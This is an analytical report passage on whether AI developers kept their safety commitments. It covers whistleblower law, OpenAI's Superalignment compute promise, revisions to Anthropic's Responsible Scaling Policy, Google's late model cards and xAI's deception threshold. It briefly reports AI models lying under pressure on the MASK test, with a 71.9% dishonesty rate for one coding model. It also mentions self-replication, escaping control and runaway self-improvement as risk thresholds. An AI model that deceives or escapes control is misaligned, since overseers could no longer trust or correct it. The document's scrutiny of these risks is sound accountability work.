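California's SB 53, the statute on safety frameworks, has also protected some AI employees since January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions are narrow.

- They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone.
- A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee may also report a violation of the statute's rules for developers. Reasonable cause to believe is enough in both cases.
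- The report may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

A developer may not retaliate against an employee for such a report or enforce a contract that prevents one, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop a covered employee from going to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who used it, and brief their directors every quarter. Outside projects now grade companies' whistleblowing policies.

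SB 53 would have done little for a Superalignment researcher in early 2024. It does not protect anyone who goes to a newspaper, and a shortage of processors for research on systems that do not yet exist is hardly a specific and substantial danger. OpenAI made the promise in a blog post, not in a safety framework, so breaking it would not have violated the duty to follow a framework. The only possible violation is of the law's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. An employee could argue that a company violates this ban when it repeats a promise of computing power that it is not keeping. The company would answer that the promise was ambiguous and that it spoke in good faith. A finance employee who could see every team's budget would probably not be a covered employee under SB 53, but an older section of California's Labor Code protects any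 employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager.

Federal law protects some whistleblowers through rules meant to protect investors. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's agreements had done this. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and it now applies to Anthropic, which went public in 2026. It could cover an employee who reports that Anthropic's leaders repeat a safety promise to investors while privately disregarding it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill specifically for AI whistleblowers in May 2025, but Congress does not appear to have passed it.

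The European Union offers wider protection to people who report breaches of its AI Act, which its general whistleblower directive has covered since August 2026. The directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and it allows them to go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the Act, and an engineer in San Francisco may be unable to use the directive because it takes effect through the laws of member states.

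None of these laws would clearly have protected a researcher who told a reporter in January 2024 that OpenAI was withholding computing power it had promised.

### Refused requests as a warning sign

When a company is short of processors, it often refuses teams' requests for more. A refusal alone therefore does little to show that the company has abandoned a promise, since it would also happen at a company that was keeping one. A refusal is more informative if the team is still well below its promised share, but Superalignment's members could not be sure they were, because nobody had told them how to calculate the share. A series of quarterly computing budgets would have been better evidence. If the budgets had shown the team's allocation staying flat while the company's total grew, its members could have asked in late 2023 when the rest was due, and even a vague answer would have been informative.

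The one early sign of trouble for outsiders was Sutskever's disappearance from view after November 2023. Goldman recalls that many people wondered whether OpenAI had pushed him out. A reporter might have asked who was now running a team that the company had called essential to its mission. But his vote against Altman was enough to explain his absence, so outsiders had no need to suspect a broken promise.

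Employees at the leading companies were also voicing general worries. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), published on 11 March 2024, described a government-commissioned report on the concerns of AI workers. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". This was two months before OpenAI closed the team, but readers cannot tell from general alarm across several companies which company is failing to keep which promise.

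### Resignations and false alarms

Leike's resignation is about the strongest signal a departure can give, because he had led the work, named the resource that was missing, and left within days of his co-leader. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had "gradually lost trust" in its leaders. The count is harder to interpret than the statements, because nobody compared it with the size of OpenAI's safety staff or the turnover at its competitors. Leike's explanation came too late to serve as a warning, since OpenAI dissolved the team on the day he gave it or shortly before.

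Other departures look similar but don't show that a company abandoned a commitment. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an Anthropic researcher left partly to write poetry, and several xAI employees announced that they were leaving. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned that September and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying, replied that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher named Marks saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

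A departing employee's statement about a particular promise is much more useful than the fact that they left. Coxon's resignation in protest that week did not show that Anthropic had broken a promise. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he did not think the company was cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company into accepting more risk. That concern applies to the whole industry and gives no date on which Anthropic broke a commitment.

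The closure of a safety team is easier to see than a refused request for computing power, and rarer than a resignation. OpenAI has closed at least three such teams: Superalignment, Campbell's AGI Readiness team later in 2024, and a mission alignment team whose closure Axios reported in February 2026. Companies reorganise for ordinary reasons, and the work may continue elsewhere. But even if a closure breaks no promise, it scatters the people who would have noticed the next shortfall, which makes later shortfalls harder to discover.

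### The warnings of November 2026

The public now learns of insiders' doubts sooner. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

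Mills had about four times as many sources as Kahn, but Mills's sources do not establish that either company has abandoned a commitment. A company that holds back a model it cannot make safe is doing what its safety framework promises. Mills's sources mostly feared a choice that executives had not yet made, whereas Kahn's described past events and named the executive who delivered the refusals.

For that reason the article may be more useful as a warning. Before any breach, regulators and investors can watch whether either company releases one of these models, and what has changed in its safeguards by then. The article also prompted statements that outsiders can hold the companies to. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent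 model to improve security. The word "may" commits Anthropic to very little, but its employees can at least check whether the training was delayed.

According to the article, some insiders want to keep the strongest models for internal use. If the companies did that, outsiders would have no release date to check and would depend even more on employees. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

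### The four dates

It is unknown when, or whether, OpenAI decided to break its promise. The company set budgets every quarter and judged flex requests one at a time, so its leaders could have denied the team computing power without ever making that decision. Internal budgets and messages from July 2023 to May 2024 might settle the question. McGrew, Murati and other senior managers knew why they refused the requests.

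The breach date depends on what OpenAI promised. If it promised to spend 20% of its July 2023 computing power on the problem by July 2027, it has not yet missed the deadline, and only the company can tell whether it is on course. If it promised the Superalignment team a steady share, it was probably in breach by early 2024, though nobody outside the company can confirm this without knowing the team's allocation. If it promised the team the computing power at any point in the four years, it broke the promise by dissolving the team, which it had done by 17 May 2024. The team's members saw requests for computing power refused, and the dissolution was public knowledge.

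The disclosure date is 17 May 2024, when Leike wrote publicly about the shortage. In an article on 21 May, Kahn connected the shortage to the 20% promise and gave the first detailed account of the refusals.

Members of the team could have known by early 2024 that OpenAI was not keeping the promise, because it had repeatedly refused their requests for computing power. If the source who described shortages from the start was right, they could perhaps have known by late 2023. Sutskever could have alerted the board before he left it in November 2023. Other employees, the attorneys general and the public had no good reason to suspect that OpenAI was breaking this particular promise until 17 May 2024, when the team no longer existed.

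## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a promise changed in public

OpenAI made its promise of computing power in a blog post and never explained how to measure it. Anthropic put its main safety promise, to stop if its safeguards were not ready, in a numbered policy. It keeps the old versions on its website and publishes a log of changes, so anyone can compare its 2023 promises with its current ones. The company withdrew the main promise in February 2026 and said so the same day, so the date is easy to establish. People dispute whether a company that changes a promise openly has kept it in any useful sense.

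### The promise of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, the main rule was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

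The policy required the third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had promised to withhold the model and stop scaling if either was missing.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy in its opening summary as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The summary made no exception for competition, but in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic had said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the risk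 publicly and press the US government to act.

The policy also has a clause on amendments. Currently, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust generally elects a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public. Anthropic must publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in the change log. The clause does not limit what the board may change, and it lets a change take effect the day it is published.

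### Nine versions in under three years

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a log of every revision since 2023. The table gives the main changes in each.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic loosened | What it tightened or added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Allows six months between full rounds of tests, up from three. A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A threshold for models that speed up AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
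| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the duty to define the next level's tests before building a model at the current level | A threshold for models that help state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard | |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever competitors do | Regular Risk Reports and published safety goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the threshold for AI research | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
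| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | | Power for the trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, with an uncertain effect | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold again, and lets fewer employees see complete Risk Reports | A duty to disclose that a public report has redactions |

Anthropic published Version 2.0 a week before it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and admitted to a few shortfalls in the policy's first year. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ran out, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also doubled the interval, explaining that a longer one would prevent rushed work. Outsiders learned of the missed deadline and the longer interval on the same day, though the delay was minor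 and the explanation is plausible.

At least one change in version 2.0 that looked like a loosening may not have been one. Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. But a participant in an online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, pointed out that the old policy had never fully specified any test either.

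The timing of the May 2025 edit is harder to defend. Anthropic made it eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it launched under ASL-3. Before the edit, the security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, with or without government backing. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that they were more likely to do so with a trick prompt than with stolen weights. It added that few employees could steal a model.

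That argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 or 2024. It edited the policy in the week before the standard first applied to a product. The edit may have avoided a breach, or it may only have tidied a footnote. An employee on the security team could have known which, but nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic could have met the older wording.

### What a comparison of texts reveals

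Readers can learn how version 2.1 changed the policy from Anthropic's policy page, the change log inside the document or a comparison of the two versions, but these give different impressions. On the policy page, Anthropic described "minor updates" and a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The page didn't mention that this replaced a duty to define the next level's tests in advance, which Anthropic said in the change log it had decided "not to maintain". That was seven weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4, for which the duty would have required tests for ASL-4.

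The most reliable tool is a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. As of late May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. The log's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers the reader to a blog post. This barely meets a duty to record the differences. But a redline of such an extensive rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text, and Anthropic explained in the new policy's introduction why it had withdrawn its main promise.

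Comparing versions of the policy gives the exact date and wording of a change, but as the May 2025 edit illustrates, it cannot show whether the company was about to break the old wording.

### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, nineteen days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). For each dangerous capability, the policy now lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

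Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ greatly from its own plans at the highest capability level. It recommends that, once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, every leading developer have security that could stop most attacks by the best state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models' behaviour systematically. It calls the goals in its published roadmap "not hard commitments".

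Anthropic's main reason is competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on with weak safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave TIME magazine a similar account. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but says it wanted to prepare for it.

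Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, is that the old rules put pressure on staff to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, since the alternative might be a pause. The company's statements support this. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR had shown in earlier research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

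Karnofsky's account of the problem is convincing, but it does not by itself justify the remedy. If employees feel pressure to report that a model is safe, a company can let outsiders decide whether it is, or it can reduce the consequences of finding it unsafe. Version 3.0 mostly reduced the consequences. Version 3.2 took a step toward outside judgment by giving the trust a say over outside reviews.

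### When Anthropic would still have to stop

Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it believes it has lost its lead.
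- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for its own. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless. In that situation, a pause would set Anthropic back the most, and the public would most want somebody to stop. Anthropic is open about this and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It also decides for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is clear or strong enough.

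### A second document for the state of California

To satisfy California's SB 53, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its voluntary policy. SB 53's fines apply to the framework, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy carries less legal risk. The Midas Project has alleged that the framework is thinner than the voluntary policy.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered that charge in public. In the voluntary policy, it says it wants to keep the text focused on the most severe risks "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face". It uses "catastrophic risk" there in the ordinary sense and deals with the statute's numerical definition elsewhere. A practical argument for this approach is that a company that could be fined for missing a goal will set modest goals, and a separate voluntary policy leaves it room to aim higher.

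Anthropic's most ambitious promises are the hardest to enforce because they are in a voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. If the pledge to pause had been in the framework, Anthropic could still have removed it later, but it could have been fined for breaking the pledge before then. California could still argue that the statute's ban on misleading statements covers the voluntary policy. Anyone tracking the commitments now has to follow both documents, since Anthropic can weaken a commitment in one without changing the other.

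### The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

The clearest test of the new policy came in the second half of 2026, over the research threshold. Anthropic considers the threshold met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress is running at twice its normal pace, plausibly because AI is doing a substantial part of the research, and is likely to accelerate further.

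Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, a company would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed the definition twice in little more than three months. In April, five days before it announced Claude Mythos Preview, it clarified that the doubling had to be in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. On 8 July it added that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed much further without AI tools. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". Each change made the threshold harder to reach, or at least ruled out a reading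 under which Anthropic might already have reached it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, listed the July change near the beginning. The company also reported that the leading indicators showed AI speeding up its progress "by less than a factor of 2".

METR then examined a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after Anthropic had narrowed that threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

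"Less than a factor of 2" could describe 1.97 or 1.2, and a reader of the public report could not tell which was closer to the actual result. Nobody can measure research progress to within 2%, so with a result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2, the company could not tell which side it was on. In Anthropic's favour, most of the relevant researchers at METR also leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

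### What investors could read

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave outsiders more texts to compare. Zinner followed one paragraph through three filings. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It also deleted a statement that no current model exceeded the threshold.

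The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the card was about one model and the filing was about the company's overall progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors and their lawyers were the most likely to see the determination, and a member of the public who followed only the safety documents would have missed it.

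The likely explanation is that a company selling shares can be liable to buyers for leaving something material out of its prospectus, while a voluntary policy carries no comparable liability. Securities filings, and the changes from one amendment to the next, are therefore useful to anyone watching for changes at an AI company that is going public. The prospectus was less informative about what Anthropic would give up for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices, and that it would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

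### What outside evaluators could tell the public

METR saw much more than any investor. It published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

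A well-informed outsider reached the right conclusion despite the redactions. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra compared METR's public report with the text of Anthropic's policy and judged, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that the company had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic announced its own determination four days later.

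Cotra could not check the basis of that determination, and neither can anyone else outside. The determination depends on forecasts, and Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help rivals speed up theirs. But the secrecy means that only people who see the forecasts can check whether the promise has been triggered.

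The number of those people inside Anthropic may be falling. Until July, the policy required the company to share complete Risk Reports with all employees who have ordinary clearance. Now the company has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic has committed not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee who spots a discrepancy is therefore freer to mention it than OpenAI's researchers were in early 2024.

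The policy also requires a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. The reviewer would assess both the redactions and the reasoning. Anthropic promises a Risk Report at least every six months, so the next should appear by about mid-February 2027.

### Whether an open amendment keeps the promise

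Anthropic followed its own procedure. It had always described the policy as one it would revise, it published the new text on time, and it stated in the introduction that it no longer made the old commitment. By its own account, it had not reached a point where the old promise required it to stop. On this view, the company kept the promise until it openly withdrew it, and nobody can accuse it of deception.

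Later events give some support to Karnofsky's argument that a threshold with lighter consequences would lead to more honest findings. In November Anthropic declared that it had met its most serious research threshold before any single model had clearly done so. It had less reason to do this when such a finding could lead to a pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was wrong to doubt the value of the Risk Reports, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Outsiders can also check the published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of a goal to find more flaws in its own safeguards than paid outsiders could, due by 1 January 2027. The company recorded it as completed on 6 October 2026.

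Critics answer that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and the timing supports them. Version 2.2 required safeguards beyond ASL-3 for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy such a model without them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026 and announced in November that it had met a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The two definitions of dramatic acceleration differ, and the company might have had the safeguards ready or used its footnote about careless rivals. But if the promise had remained in place, Anthropic would probably have had to consider within nine months whether it required a pause.

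The argument about competitors also raises the question of what had changed, since Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a company that promises to stop alone must expect others to carry on. By October 2024 it had written an exception for this problem. The company seems to have changed its view of how likely it was to have to act on the promise. That is an understandable reason to withdraw a promise, but it is also the reason critics had feared.

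The fairest reading is that Anthropic followed its policy's amendment rules when it dropped its pledge to pause. An openly revocable promise still has value because it obliges a company to explain itself on a known date, and OpenAI's researchers would have been better off with one. The weakness is in the amendment clause, which let Anthropic publish version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so nobody had time to object while the old rule still applied. If the clause had required twelve months' notice, the pledge would have remained in force until February 2027, well after the November determination. A company could accept such a delay and still revise its policy as it learns from experience.

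On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, although no binding promise required it to (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the suspicion that the company dropped its pledge because it would never stop for anything. But Anthropic can end the pause whenever it chooses, and the pause covers only general release, whereas the 2023 pledge also covered training. In the essay announcing the pause, Anthropic's chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

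### The four dates

The commitment was that Anthropic would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, even if its competitors did.

Anthropic's leaders had almost certainly decided to withdraw the promise by 19 February 2026. Version 3.0 introduced the roadmap of safety goals, and at least one of those goals carries that date. They probably decided earlier, since a complete rewrite takes time and needed the board's approval. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors and the trustees would have known. Some employees may have known too, because that month Anthropic issued an internal policy on reporting violations that matched the new version.

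No public evidence shows that Anthropic trained or released a model that the old rule would have forbidden, so no breach date is known. The rule ended on 24 February 2026, and that is the breach date if withdrawing the promise counts as breaking it. Confirming an earlier breach would require Anthropic's internal test results and security records, which only its staff could see.

The disclosure date is certain because Anthropic published version 3.0 and its reasons on 24 February 2026. Regulators, customers and competitors could read them immediately. Investors who bought shares in the public offering could read the text eight months before the first prospectus.

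The notice date is more debatable, because there were earlier signs. From October 2024, a reader who studied the footnotes knew that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was careless. By May 2025, Anthropic had visibly dropped or narrowed two requirements in the weeks before its first ASL-3 release. On 10 February 2026, it admitted that it was struggling to rule out a dangerous capability. Together these were good reasons to doubt that Anthropic would keep the pledge when doing so became difficult.

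The earlier edits gave no reason to think that Anthropic had already given up the pledge. The company restated it in May 2025, and its statement of 10 February still described what the old policy required. Most of the material changes Zhu traced across the industry weakened a commitment, so the earlier edits did little to distinguish Anthropic from other companies. For the public, the notice date is therefore the disclosure date, 24 February 2026. Employees who saw the drafts had notice some days or weeks earlier, when they could still have objected before the promise was dropped.

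## Google and xAI: promises an outsider can check against a calendar or a number

Google and xAI have made promises that are much easier to check than Anthropic's promise to pause, since nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close it came to breaking it. Between them, Google and xAI have promised to publish a document by a certain month, to report on major models, and to hold back any model that scores above a certain number on a test. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the companies publish, and critics noticed most of the apparent departures within days or weeks.

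### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a safety report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published a report. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the release.

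Critics said the delay broke several promises. Fortune (2025) lists the 2023 White House commitments and a voluntary code of conduct from October 2023. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* adds Google's 2024 pledge to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and appropriate uses. Google had announced the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to fall under these promises.

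The card did not satisfy the critics either. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025) reports a complaint that Google last published dangerous-capability test results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. In the card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. Fortune says a longer report appeared in late June, three months after the first release.

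In an open letter in August 2025, a group of British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. The company replied that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But Google has said that it gave the institute the model only after the March release, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it.

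Google's main defence was that the March release was experimental and that full documentation would follow with the finished version. This has some merit, because the White House text set no deadline for reports and a company may learn about a model's faults from early users. But the public was already using the model, and in the April card Google described the preview as its "most advanced model for complex tasks". If a report is due only when a company stops calling a model experimental, the company can set its own deadline. The 22-day gap is clear, but whether it broke a promise depends on what counts as a release.

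### An upgraded Deep Think without a new card

Google did better with its next generation of models. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that it published safety results for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025. Google was also careful at first with Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer before it answers. The earlier version had its own model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google was still testing the Gemini 3 version for safety before a full release.

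In its safety framework, as quoted by Gallagher, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think without new safety results. The upgrade scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The organisation behind the test verified the scores, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*.

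A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Those were presumably the ones in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The spokesperson later added that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that the framework did not technically require new tests, but that Google had done some and would share them shortly. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.

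The dates, the scores, the missing card and Google's replies are established. The Midas Project infers from the timing that Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor. The inference is plausible and would explain the jump in scores, but a week's gap between two products does not prove that they share a model.

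Even if the inference is wrong, Google may have been obliged to run new evaluations. A score that nearly triples looks like a material increase, but The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* shows that the gain was uneven. On a test that includes images, Deep Think scored 81.5% against 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its programming contest rating rose much more, from 2,512 to 3,455, and programming skill matters for cyberattacks.

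Google's critics face a harder problem, because the quoted clause promises an evaluation but not its publication. If Google ran the extra tests before the launch, it may have kept that promise even though outsiders saw nothing. On its *Frontier safety* web page, Google DeepMind does tell readers that they can see the "full results" of its evaluations in its safety reports. Outsiders could establish the exact day on which the report was missing, but not whether Google had skipped a test.

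### xAI's framework arrives six months late

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had committed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 10 February, xAI (2025) published a draft that applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered none of the models people were using. The company promised an updated version within three months, and repeated the promise when it reissued the draft on 20 February (xAI, 2025).

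The new deadline was 10 May counting from the first draft, or 20 May counting from the second. xAI missed both. The Midas Project pointed out the missed deadline that month. A news report, *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, also described the project's complaint that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether one existed.

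xAI did not publish a full framework until 20 August 2025, when it also released a card for Grok 4. Its February draft was on time, which shows that a company can meet even a firm deadline in form only.

### The rule on lying

The August framework contained two numerical limits. For deception, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains how it works:

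1. The tester puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, and records its answer.
2. The tester asks separately, without the pressure, what the model believes.
3. The answer counts as a lie if the model's stated beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them.

The dishonesty rate is the number of lies divided by the number of questions. Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers from a model whose beliefs keep changing. So a model with a rate of 49% did not necessarily tell the truth in the other 51% of cases.

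A limit of one lie in two questions is very generous. *AI Lab Watch* also objects, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, that MASK has "almost nothing to do with" the risk of a misaligned model causing a catastrophe. The rule was still a clear commitment, because it named a public test, a number and a consequence.

### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI announced its next model, Grok Code Fast 1, on 28 August, eight days after the date on the framework. The model writes software, and the announcement quoted in TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* offered it free through GitHub Copilot and six other coding tools. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, the company reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It had tested the final version of the model, using the same method as for Grok 4, so the figure measures what the rule was about.

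xAI wrote that it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". Gallagher reads this as a claim that the threshold did not apply. In fact xAI did not mention the threshold in the card. The rule covered "system deployment" and made no exception for coding, and xAI had run the test because, as it acknowledged in the same card, people could use the model for general chat.

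xAI had a better defence in a clause of its framework, which allowed that the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark". xAI did not cite the clause, and the example it gave was a release to trusted parties, not a free public one. If the clause did cover Grok Code Fast 1, it could probably excuse almost any breach.

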